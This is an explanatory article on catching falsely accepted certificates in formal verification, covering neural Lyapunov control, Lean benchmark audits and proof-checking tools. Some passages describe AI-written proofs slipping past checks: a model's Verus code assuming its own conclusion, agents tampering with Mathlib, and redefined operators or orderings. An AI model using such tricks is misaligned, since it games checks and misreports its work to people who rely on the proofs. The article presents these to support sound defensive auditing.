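# Independent re-checks that catch wrongly accepted certificates in formal verification

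## What a certificate claims and how a false one gets accepted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone has tried. The property may be that a controller always brings a machine back to rest, or that a loop never reads past the end of an array. Often the hard part is finding a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose validity implies the property. It may be a function, a logical formula or a written-out proof. After that, one only has to check a short list of conditions.

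Engineers long found certificates by hand, which *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes as taking a good deal of intuition and luck. Now a *learner*, an untrusted program or AI model, often proposes the certificate. A *verifier* is the program that first accepts or rejects the proposal, often by calling a solver. A *checker* is a separate program that re-examines a result the verifier has accepted. Checkers are necessary because of *unsound acceptance*, in which the verifier accepts a certificate that does not establish the claim.

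### The learner–verifier loop

In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) separates the certificate from the proof rule behind it. A proof rule is a theorem of the form "if a function with these properties exists, the system meets its requirement". The learner generates a candidate function from finitely many sample points, and the verifier searches the whole domain for a counterexample. Each counterexample becomes a new sample for the learner. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

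Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, apply this loop to balancing problems. Their learner adjusts a controller and a function V whose value should fall as the system runs. It scores the pair on sampled states by the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, V̇), plus V(0)², where V̇ is the rate of change of V along the motion, and lowers the score by gradient descent. Because a score of zero on the samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold between them, a solver searches the whole region for a state that breaks one. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the samples and resumes training. Otherwise, the loop stops and accepts the certificate. *PolarNet* (2026) still describes this as the scheme that several neural Lyapunov methods follow. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, find counterexamples during training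 with gradient attacks, which need less computation, and run a strong verifier only afterwards.

The learner doesn't need to be trusted, because a correct verifier accepts only true claims even if the learner is faulty or adversarial. The result therefore depends entirely on the verifier's final answer. The loop raises the chance of a false acceptance because it keeps proposing candidates until one passes. If the verifier wrongly passes one bad candidate in 10,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance over 400 bad candidates is about 4%.

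A verifier is *sound* if everything it accepts is true, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is true. An *incomplete* verifier rejects, or gives up on, some valid claims. For example, F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 is positive on the interval from 0 to 1, where its smallest value is 0.05, at x = 0.5. A crude verifier might bound each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, it would conclude that F is at least −0.7, which is correct but too weak to prove that F is positive. If the verifier cuts the interval into 16 equal pieces and repeats the calculation on each, the worst bound is −0.0125, which is still too weak. With 32 pieces, the worst bound is +0.01875, which proves the claim.

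Neural-network verifiers do the same with much better bounds. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that first searches for a counterexample using gradients, then computes one bound over the whole region, and then splits the region into pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". They call the splitting stage complete, but it runs under a time limit, so it can also end in "unknown". Incompleteness is the lesser fault because an "unknown" takes time but misleads nobody.

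### Why an UNSAT answer is hard to confirm

To prove a claim, a verifier gives the solver the claim's negation. If the claim is that V̇ is negative throughout a region, the solver searches for a state in the region where V̇ is zero or more. The answer SAT ("satisfiable") comes with such a state. The answer UNSAT ("unsatisfiable") means that no assignment satisfies the constraints, and people usually read it as "no counterexample exists".

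A toy network from Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shows how checking an UNSAT answer differs from checking a SAT one. The network computes h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then y = ReLU(−2h) + 2·ReLU(h), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Suppose a solver must decide whether y can be −1 or less when x₁ and x₂ both lie between 1 and 2. If it answered "yes, at (2, 1)", anyone could compute h = 1 and y = 2 at that point and reject the answer. The correct answer is UNSAT, which no single run of the network can show. In this case it is easy to prove, because y is the sum of two terms that cannot be negative.

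Larger networks rarely allow such a short argument. Each ReLU has two linear pieces, and the solver may have to split the problem into a case for each, so 40 undecided ReLUs can produce 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. The evidence for UNSAT is then a tree of case splits with a contradiction at every leaf. For linear constraints, that contradiction is shown by a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into a false statement. In practice, solvers avoid most splits by deducing tighter bounds, but *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) gives a reason not to expect short proofs of UNSAT in every case. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every SAT answer has a short proof. A method that always produced short proofs of UNSAT would establish that NP = coNP. Whether that equality holds is a major open problem, so such a method may be impossible.

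Running the input is thus enough to expose a wrong SAT answer, but an UNSAT answer without a proof looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Three certificates and their conditions

Let x be the state of a system, π its controller and ẋ = f(x, π(x)) its motion, with an equilibrium x\* where the motion stops. A *Lyapunov function* is a differentiable function V, a sort of generalised energy, with

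- V(x\*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region,
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in the region.

It proves asymptotic stability, meaning that a system that starts close enough to x\* stays close and converges to it. The level sets of V determine how close the system must start. If the set {V ≤ c} lies inside the region, no trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. If a system starts inside the region but outside every such set, there is no guarantee, because it can leave the region while V is still falling.

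For a system that moves in steps, x → g(x), the last condition becomes V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0. In an example from Yang and colleagues, each step multiplies the state by 0.9, and V is the squared length of the state. Each step therefore reduces V by 19%, to 0.81 of its previous value, so the condition holds for κ = 0.1.

Practical verifiers usually prove slightly less than the textbook theorem. Both V and V̇ are zero at x\*, so numerical methods struggle with strict inequalities nearby, and continuous-time verification commonly leaves out a small neighbourhood of x\*. Li and colleagues state the weaker guarantee using two levels, c₁ < c₂. If V falls fast enough between the levels and no trajectory can escape through the sides of the verified box, then every trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c₂} enters {V ≤ c₁} in finite time and remains there. The theorem does not establish whether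 the trajectory converges to x\*.

A *barrier function* h separates safe states from unsafe ones. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, Xᵤ the unsafe set and C = {x : h(x) ≤ 0}. The conditions are

- X₀ ⊆ C, and C ∩ Xᵤ is empty,
- ḣ(x) ≤ −α(h(x)) for every x, where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

It proves safety, meaning that a system that starts in X₀ never enters Xᵤ. On the edge of C, where h = 0, the second condition prevents h from rising, so the state cannot leave C. Dawson and colleagues use this form. Li and colleagues put the safe set at h ≥ 0 and reverse the inequality, so anyone who takes h from one text and the condition from the other will check the wrong condition.

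An *inductive invariant* does the same work for programs. Write Init(s) for "s is a starting state", T(s, s′) for "one step can lead from s to s′" and Safe(s) for the desired property. A formula I is an inductive invariant that establishes Safe if

- Init(s) ⇒ I(s),
- I(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′),
- I(s) ⇒ Safe(s).

A formula that meets all three conditions proves that every state the program can reach is safe. Suppose a loop starts with n = 0 and adds 2 on each pass, so n never equals 7. The formula "n ≠ 7" is true of every state the loop reaches, but it fails the second condition, that each step must preserve the formula, because it allows n = 5 and the next step leads to 7. The formula "n is even" meets all three conditions. A verifier that rejects "n ≠ 7" has therefore found a problem with the certificate, not a bug in the loop.

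### Two running cases

Case A is a neural controller that balances a pendulum upright. It is a composite. The equation of motion comes from *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018):

mℓ²θ̈ = mgℓ sin θ − βθ̇ + u,

where θ is the angle from upright, u the motor's torque, m the mass, ℓ the length, g gravity and β the friction coefficient. With m = 0.1 kg, ℓ = 0.5 m, β = 0.2 and g = 9.81, the values that *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) lists for its pendulum, the equation becomes θ̈ = 19.62 sin θ − 8θ̇ + 40u. The motor can deliver at most 4 newton-metres, about 8.15 times mgℓ, which is the looser of two limits in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). A small network computes u from θ and θ̇, and a second network is the candidate V.

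The question put to the solver follows Chang and colleagues, whose own controllers were mostly linear: is there a state with 0.04 ≤ θ² + θ̇² ≤ 36 where V ≤ 0 or V̇ ≥ 0? The solver answered UNSAT. If that is right, V satisfies its conditions out to radius 6, except within radius 0.2 of the balance point. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a pendulum at rest that is tilted by less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

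Chang and colleagues rely on the solver dReal, which is delta-complete, meaning that its counterexamples may be spurious by a small margin δ but its UNSAT answers are exact. This property is proved for the algorithm, and the proof does not guarantee that a given run of the program carried out the algorithm faithfully.

Case B is an invented theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that combines a language for writing statements and proofs with software that checks them. An engineer has a rate limiter that should never let a motor command change by more than d in one step. The code is `step prev req d = min req (prev + d)`, where `prev` is the last command, `req` is the requested one, and all values are natural numbers. An AI model translates this requirement into the line `step prev req d - prev ≤ d` and proves it using a lemma from a second file that the model also wrote. Lean reports no errors.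 But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 100 is 0. With d = 5, a previous command of 100 and a request for 0, the command drops by 100 in one step and the theorem still holds.

### Six ways for a false claim to get through

Several steps connect what a person wants to what a machine does. The person writes a formal statement of the desired property, and software translates it, together with the program or network, into a formula. A solver produces an answer, a checker may check it, and a report records it. Someone then switches on the real system. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) divides the process further for a network inside a larger program. One must prove a property of the network, then show that it implies a property of the network with its input and output conversions, and then show that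 this second property implies the property of the whole program. Neural network solvers handle only the first of these proofs.

An error can enter at any link. The six failure classes follow the order of the chain, and the examples are invented.

1. A *wrong statement* arises between intention and formal statement: what was proved is not what was meant. An engineer wants a drone to return to hover without climbing above 10 metres, but writes down only that it returns to hover. The certificate is valid, and the drone climbs to 40 metres on its way back.

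2. An *assumed step* is a hole in the argument itself: part of the proof was assumed and not proved. A Lean proof about a sorting routine uses a lemma whose proof is the single word `sorry`, the keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The lemma is false for lists with repeated entries, and so is the theorem.

3. An *encoding error* occurs in translation: the formula given to the solver does not match the program, network or property. An export script drops the final operation that caps a controller's torque. The solver proves, correctly, that a motor of unlimited strength would balance the pendulum.

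4. A *solver error* is a wrong answer to the formula as it stands, through rounding or a bug. The true minimum of some margin is −0.0000002, and the solver's rounded arithmetic makes it +0.0000001. The solver answers UNSAT to a formula that has a solution.

5. A *checker error* comes between the solver's answer and the report: the program that re-checks the result accepts something invalid. A checker examines every branch of a proof tree but never tests whether the branches cover all inputs. One branch is missing, and the counterexample lies there.

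6. An *execution gap* opens at the last link: the running system behaves differently from the model that was verified. The model assumes that the controller reads the angle instantly, while on the bench each reading arrives 30 milliseconds late. The pendulum falls, although every inequality in the certificate is true.

Rounding can belong to more than one class. It is a solver error if it makes the solver return a wrong answer, and an execution gap if it makes the deployed network behave differently from what was proved. Models of physical systems raise a similar question. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaces the pendulum's equations with a network fitted to simulated data, so the proof applies to the fitted network. The controller also balanced the pendulum in simulations with the original equations, which is encouraging but does not prove stability under those equations.

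In Case B, the statement was wrong, and everything after the first link worked. Case A remains open because the solver returned UNSAT and we can't yet tell whether that answer is correct.

### What makes a re-check independent

A re-check is independent of a result to the extent that the mistake that caused a false acceptance would not also make the re-check pass. Running the same solver again on the same file with the same settings will usually repeat the mistake.

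Re-checking a result with different code guards against bugs, provided the two programs do not share the library that contains the bug. Using different arithmetic guards against rounding errors, as when exact replay recomputes a solver's result with rational numbers to avoid rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the first proof checker for the network verifier Marabou had its own procedure but ran inside Marabou and, like the verifier, used floating-point numbers.

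The encoding matters as much as the solver. If the export script in case A had dropped the torque cap, ten solvers could all correctly report UNSAT for the exported file. Only someone who rebuilt the formula from the original network, or ran that network, would notice the error. Having different authors helps catch misreadings. The AI model that wrote the theorem line in case B is an unreliable check on whether the line captures the engineer's sentence, and a second model with similar training may interpret that sentence the same way.

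A re-check differs most from the original check when it uses different evidence. A simulated or physical run of the pendulum does not rely on the solver's formula, so it can expose errors that no re-reading of the proof would reveal. But a run covers only some of the states, and a simulator that uses the same equations as the proof will repeat any errors in them.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) sets two further conditions for a proof checker: it should be much simpler than the verifier, and there should be strong guarantees that its own code is correct. The kernel of a proof assistant, the small part that alone decides whether a proof is valid, follows the same idea. A checker that meets both conditions still depends on the statement it receives. Even a flawless kernel, newly written by different people, would accept case B, because the proof is valid and the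 error was made before it. When the verifier and its checker both accept the same invalid result, this is called a *common-mode failure*, and its likelihood depends on which links of the chain they share.

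## Checking that the specification says what was meant

Most of the later checks take the formal statement as given, as the kernel does in case B. The first re-check is therefore to compare the statement with what was meant, which a reviewer can do without reading the proof.

### A review in six steps

The reviewer needs the original requirement, the formal statement and every definition that the statement uses.

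1. Unfold every definition, down to the arithmetic, and write the unit and number type beside each variable. In case B this means looking up what the minus sign does to natural numbers in Lean.
2. List the hypotheses and quantifiers in order. A safety claim needs "at every time t". If someone writes "at some time t", the starting instant satisfies the claim and any machine passes.
3. Test the statement on known instances, at least one that should satisfy it and one that should not. In case B, a drop from 100 to 0 with d = 5 should fail, and it passes.
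4. Try to prove the negation, by looking for values that meet the hypotheses and break the conclusion. Then set the conclusion aside and try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.
5. Mutate the program: break it on purpose, in a way the requirement forbids, and run the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts, the specification probably does not cover whatever you broke.
6. Ask a second person, who has not seen the requirement, to restate the formal text in prose. Compare the two.

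The second half of step 4 is easy to skip. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems written in Lean. The problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N, and the formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. However, Lean's library counts 0 as a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 leaves it unchanged. No word meets the hypotheses, so a prover can derive a contradiction from them and then prove any conclusion. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

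### A pendulum limit in the wrong unit

Suppose the engineer in case A adds a safety requirement: after a release at rest from a small tilt, the pendulum must never lean more than 30 degrees. She copies the range of starting angles, 0.17, from the controller's settings, which are in radians. She copies the limit, 30, from the requirements sheet. Her formal statement is

for every θ₀ with |θ₀| ≤ 0.17 and every t ≥ 0, |θ(t)| ≤ 30,

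where θ(t) is the angle at time t after a release from θ₀. The limit should have been 0.52.

Suppose a poor controller lets the pendulum swing out to 50 degrees, or 0.87 radians, before it recovers. This violates the requirement but satisfies the statement by a wide margin, so a learner can find a valid barrier function for the statement as written. The solver correctly returns UNSAT, and exact replay, a second solver and a proof kernel all confirm the result. Even a simulation reports no violations if the test script reads its limit from the same file.

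Step 1 of the review should be enough to catch the error. The equation θ̈ = 19.62 sin θ − 8θ̇ + 40u holds only if θ is in radians, so the limit is 30 radians, almost five full turns. If the reviewer misses this, step 2 won't help, because both quantifiers are right. Step 3 will expose the error, because a horizontal pendulum, at θ = 1.57, should break the limit but doesn't. Step 4 won't catch it, since the statement is true and its hypotheses are consistent.

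Step 5 switches the motor off by setting u = 0. E = ½θ̇² + 19.62 cos θ changes at the rate −8θ̇², so it never rises. A pendulum released at rest from a tilt θ₀ starts with E = 19.62 cos θ₀, which is less than the 19.62 it would need to return to the top. It falls and settles at the bottom without completing a turn, so |θ| stays below 6.28. The safety statement is therefore true of a pendulum with no motor, which strongly suggests that it does not describe balancing. With the limit corrected to 0.52, the same mutation fails, as it should, because the unpowered pendulum released from 0.17 passes the limit in about 0.7 seconds.

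Step 6 catches the error only if the second reader states the unit. "It never turns through more than 30 radians" exposes the error, but "The angle never exceeds 30" matches the requirements sheet, so the error goes unnoticed.

### The audit of Lean benchmarks

Researchers compare AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of formal statements to prove. A benchmark can be wrong even though the kernel checks every proof, because a formal statement may not express what was meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 released versions of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with 10,318 statements in all.

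Their method automates parts of steps 1 and 4. Lean gives a value to operations that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, 2/0 is 0, and so is the real square root of a negative number. A checking program looks for such an operation, say a/b, and tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero. It reports a finding only if it fails to prove this. Other programs search for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

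The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed (one passage in the paper gives 399). The other 4,435, about 92%, are flags without that confirmation.

| Kind of finding | Count | What it usually establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Division by something that may be zero | 1,518 | A hazard to look at |
| Natural-number subtraction that may stop at zero | 796 | A hazard to look at |
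| Square root, logarithm or similar, perhaps outside its domain | 540 | A hazard to look at |
| Integer division that drops a fraction | 538 | A hazard to look at |
| Axiom declared in the file | 199 | The file assumes something without proof |
| Counterexample | 79 | The statement is false |

Axiom declarations appear to make up half of the 398 confirmed findings, since all 199 axioms are in ProverBench, which has 208 of those findings. An axiom in a file is a defect in the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the statement beside it is wrong, so 398 may overstate the number of wrong statements. The published breakdown does not show where the remaining 120 or so confirmations fall.

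Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 also does not give an error rate, because the audit counts forks separately, and two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements and contribute the same 74 findings each. The full FormalMath collection gives a cleaner figure of 141 confirmed findings over 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per hundred, though one statement can trigger several findings.

The flags are still worth keeping. The researchers labelled 55 of them by hand, all from ProverBench, and judged 42 to be real problems. Case B would also have been flagged, because none of its hypotheses guarantees that the new command is at least as large as the old one.

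Such programs miss many defects. Some formal statements drop part of the question. For example, a miniF2F version of an Olympiad problem keeps the inequality but omits "determine when equality occurs". Others use the wrong number type or the wrong concept from Lean's library, or leave out a condition. Human auditors also make mistakes. The paper's leading example of a missing condition is a ProofNet exercise about linear maps that omits "finite-dimensional", which the paper calls essential. But the result holds in any dimension, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library includes, so the formal statement is true and more general than the textbook's.

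For someone deciding whether to believe an accepted proof, it matters most whether a specification error makes a true claim false or a false claim provable. One FormalMath problem claims that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. When a = 1, the number is 2, which b = 1 gives in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. No other b gives 2 in Lean either, so the true claim has become false. This error wastes a prover's time but misleads nobody about the claim, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of it. In case B, the same quirk of subtraction caused the more dangerous error of making a false claim provable.

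Correcting faulty benchmark statements raised some scores and lowered others. Two AI provers solved none of 20 statements with confirmed faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. The provers they tested did worse on ProofNet after its weakened statements were repaired.

### Machines that review machine-written statements

AI models now write many formal statements, and an obvious way to save effort is to have other models review them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems whose faults they knew from community reports and comparisons between versions. They gave each model the informal problem, the Lean statement and a description of one type of error, and asked whether that error was present. With six types of error, there were 552 questions.

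Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were genuine. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its alarms genuine. The models did best where something was missing or a definition was wrong, and worst on mistranslation. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines the two measures, Sonnet reached 0.51 for missing or incorrect conditions and 0.18 for translation errors. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test set came from places where people had already found faults, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in a cleaner collection.

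The researchers also used models to discard false alarms from the checking programs. On the 55 labelled flags, GPT-5.2 wrongly dismissed seven of the 42 real problems. It cut ProverBench's list from 427 flags to 277, and the paper reports that every known real problem stayed on the list. That seems inconsistent with the seven dismissals, since the 55 flags also came from ProverBench. Until someone explains the difference, it's safer to use a model to decide which flags a person reads first than to let it delete any.

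A prover can also expose a bad statement by proving it too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. A surprisingly short proof of something hard is a reason to go back to step 1.

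### Mutating verified systems

The case for step 5 comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, EuroSys 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers and come with machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, disturbed the network and file system during test runs, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

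The researchers found 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in verification tools and eleven in what they call the shim layer. This layer connects the verified part to the network and disk, and can be tested by running the code. (They mention four tool bugs at one point, but list three.) They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Among 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs, but the researchers warn against a direct comparison because those systems are much larger and have far more users.

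IronFleet's specification had a bug. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's server discarded the duplicate, but the specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch that feature off, and the verifier still accepted the program. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value. Deriving an absurd consequence like this usefully extends step 4, because it shows what the specification permits without changing the program.

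IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. They already knew of it, and as they understood the guarantee, it did not include handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Mutation had exposed a disagreement about what the guarantee meant, which only the people involved could settle.

The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. In it, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, so anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. The check read the post a second time instead of the photo, so it always passed.

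Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a tool that makes such mutations at random in functions the developer chooses. On three IronFleet functions, it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that no longer discarded duplicates and still passed. At one minute per attempt, the third function would take more than five days. Someone who knows what the program should do can usually choose a revealing mutation much faster. A mutation that still passes doesn't prove there is a fault, because it may have removed something the requirement never asked for.

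### The dispute over CE Labs' cryptographic libraries

Specifications written by experts can also fail step 3. The company Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and proved parts of it correct with the verification language F\*. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries. Its posts call the developer CE Labs, a business that Cryspen spun off only in June, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).

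Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He said that two recent libcrux bugs were in unverified parts, a fallback routine and a wrapper, and that the repository documents which modules have proofs. But he acknowledged that developers had twice found bugs in the specifications of an older library, HACL\*.

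Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded by reporting three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers. The simplest concerns decompression, which turns a d-bit number y into 3329·y/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest integer. Whole-number division rounds down, so rounding to the nearest integer requires adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification added 1,664, which is the right constant for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 10, zero therefore decompresses to 1,664/1,024, which rounds down to 1 instead of the correct 0.

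A single test on the input zero, with a suitable d, would have exposed this. Symbolic Software claims that the specification is wrong on every input for all five values of d that it lists. This is slightly overstated, because with d = 11, zero gives 1,664/2,048, which rounds down to the correct 0.

The second fault was a missing transform in the specification of encryption. The third was a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them, while the project's status file listed the modules as verified. Symbolic Software also says that in the first two cases the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong.

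Bhargavan's post predates these three findings and does not address them. The revised version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a preprint by a party to the dispute, reports 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in "formally verified specification and proof code". By that count, none was in running code covered by a completed proof. Bhargavan's sentence is therefore true if "code" means the program that runs, but not if a user took "verified" to mean that the program was proved to match the published standard, because a proof against the wrong formula could not have shown that.

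The developers accepted some of the reports about running code. Symbolic Software (2026) records that the developers fixed two faults in ML-DSA, a signature standard, on 4 March. A security advisory in the GCVE database credits Kobeissi as the first to report two other bugs, which they also fixed.

### What the hours buy

Reviewing the statement of a single certificate takes little time, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Reviewing thousands requires setting priorities. At five minutes each, a person would need about 270 hours to check the 3,250 findings in the full FormalMath collection, so it makes sense to begin with the 141 confirmed ones. Gemini Flash without extended reasoning reviewed all 92 test problems for only 48 cents, but someone still has to read its alarms, 72% of which were false.

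Reviewers can miss some errors even after many hours of careful reading. If the requirement itself is wrong, a faithful restatement will repeat the error, so comparing the two won't reveal it. A ProverBench problem gives the wrong formula for the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy because its source swapped x and u. The formula is x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u = y − 2x. With n = 1 it gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40. Reviewers also tend to pass a certificate that holds vacuously because its hypotheses contradict each other. Each hypothesis looks reasonable by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone tries to derive it.

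A reviewer with time for only two steps should keep the known-instance and mutation checks, because others can reproduce their results. The result of a careful reading depends on who does it and how tired they are.

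## Auditing a proof for assumed steps

A proof of the right statement may still rest on unproved assumptions. Every practical proof tool lets users assume a fact instead of proving it, which is useful for leaving gaps while they work and necessary for some facts about hardware or outside libraries. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) begins with a hand-written proof of a linked list in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The proof covers 16 functions and contains nine `assume` statements, which is reasonable for a first draft. The danger is that the assumptions stay in and someone takes the tool's "0 errors" to mean that everything was proved.

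### Ways to leave a step unproved

| Construct | Tool | What the tool accepts without proof |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Lean | The current goal, with a warning |
| `axiom` | Lean, Verus | The declared statement |
| `native_decide` | Lean | An answer computed by compiled code |
| `assume` | Dafny, Verus, F\* | The stated fact, from that line on |
| `admit` | Verus, F\* | The current goal |
| `external_body` | Verus | A function's stated guarantee, whatever its body does |
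| `{:verify false}` | Dafny | Everything in the marked method |
| `{:extern}` | Dafny | The stated guarantee of code outside Dafny |

Lean replaces `sorry` with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The kernel permits axioms, so it accepts the result as a valid proof from that axiom. It also accepts proofs that use an axiom the user declared, but Lean doesn't warn about those as it does about `sorry`.

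The command `native_decide` also adds an assumption, though less obviously. Some statements can be settled by calculation, such as "exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors". Lean's kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds an axiom that the answer is right. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on any faster replacements that people have supplied for library functions. If a replacement disagrees with the original definition on a single input, it may be possible to prove a falsehood.

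Dafny, Verus and F\* pass their verification conditions to a solver, which takes assumed facts as given. After `assume(false)`, it can prove anything. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a subtler example, written by a language model. The function should return true only if every number in a list is below a threshold. The model's code loops through the list correctly, then assumes that every number is below the threshold and returns true. Verus would also have accepted the function if the loop had skipped half the list. F\* also has an option that admits every solver query. Symbolic Software complained of this sort of gap in libcrux, saying that the default build accepted proofs without checking them.

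### The Lean audit in order

Call the theorem in case B `step_bounded`, and suppose that the lemma in the second file ends in `sorry`.

1. Build from clean sources. Copy only the Lean source files, no compiled ones, to a machine with your own copy of Lean and of Mathlib, its main mathematics library. Use a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures, keeps the AI agent in one container and the checker in another. The agent can tamper with its own Mathlib, but only its source file leaves the container.
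2. Read the warnings for every file. Lean prints "declaration uses 'sorry'" where the gap occurs, which in case B is the second file. The main file looks perfect. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the blue double check mark in the editor appears beside a theorem even when something it depends on contains a `sorry`.
3. List the axioms. In a file of your own that imports the proof, write `#print axioms step_bounded`. This follows the dependencies all the way down.
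4. Compare the list with Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes two related elements equal once you group related elements together. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.
5. Match the theorem against a reference statement that you trust.

A clean listing for case B would look like this:

```
'step_bounded' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
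```

With the unfinished lemma, it would look like this:

```
'step_bounded' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx]
```

A shorter or empty list is fine. Any axiom outside the three needs an explanation. The lemma in case B is true, so the engineer could replace the `sorry` with a real proof and get the clean listing, although the statement would still be wrong.

The same audit works in Rocq, another proof assistant, with the command `Print Assumptions`. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) runs this command on proofs written by AI agents, after recompiling each file alone in a clean directory. It also forbids the agents from adding imports, because imports can hide redefinitions.

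### Matching the theorem against a trusted reference

Step 5 is needed because of redefinitions. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" between natural numbers mean multiplication. The second proves 1 + 0 = 0, which is true because it now means 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, the axiom listing is clean, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build verified Lean software, describes a similar trick with decimal numbers. Lean gives their standard ordering a priority of about 1,000, so an ordering declared with priority 2,000 replaces it throughout the repository, including in specifications the agent never edited.

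SafeVerify is one of two tools that automate the comparison. It takes a compiled reference file, in which `sorry` may stand for the missing proofs, and a compiled submission. According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it first replays the contents of both files through the kernel. It then checks that the submission contains every declaration in the reference, with the same name, kind and type. Definitions must also have the same body, unless the reference left them unfinished. Finally, it allows only the three standard axioms. By default it doesn't replay imported files. In case B it should still find the `sorry` in the second file, because the search for axioms follows dependencies, but it could miss a declaration that someone had added there without the kernel checking it.

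Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. According to its Reservoir page, Comparator builds the reference and the submission in sandboxes, exports both, and compares every declaration that the theorem's statement uses. This comparison catches the false "+" because the two statements refer to different operations. Comparator then checks the axioms against a permitted list and replays the exported proof through Lean's kernel, outside the sandbox. The guarantee holds only if you haven't already compiled the submission on the same machine, where it could have altered your reference. Steps 1 to 4 should therefore run on a disposable machine.

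The comparison is reliable only if the reference is correct. If the engineer in case B copies the model's own line into the reference file, both tools will accept the proof. If she instead writes that the new command is at most `prev + d`, and that `prev` is at most the new command plus `d`, the submission no longer matches. No valid proof of her statement exists, because a previous command of 100, a request for 0 and `d = 5` would require 100 ≤ 5.

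Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need a further check by a person. Comparator's page describes a hypothetical challenge that asks for a proposition and a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a submission can give the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

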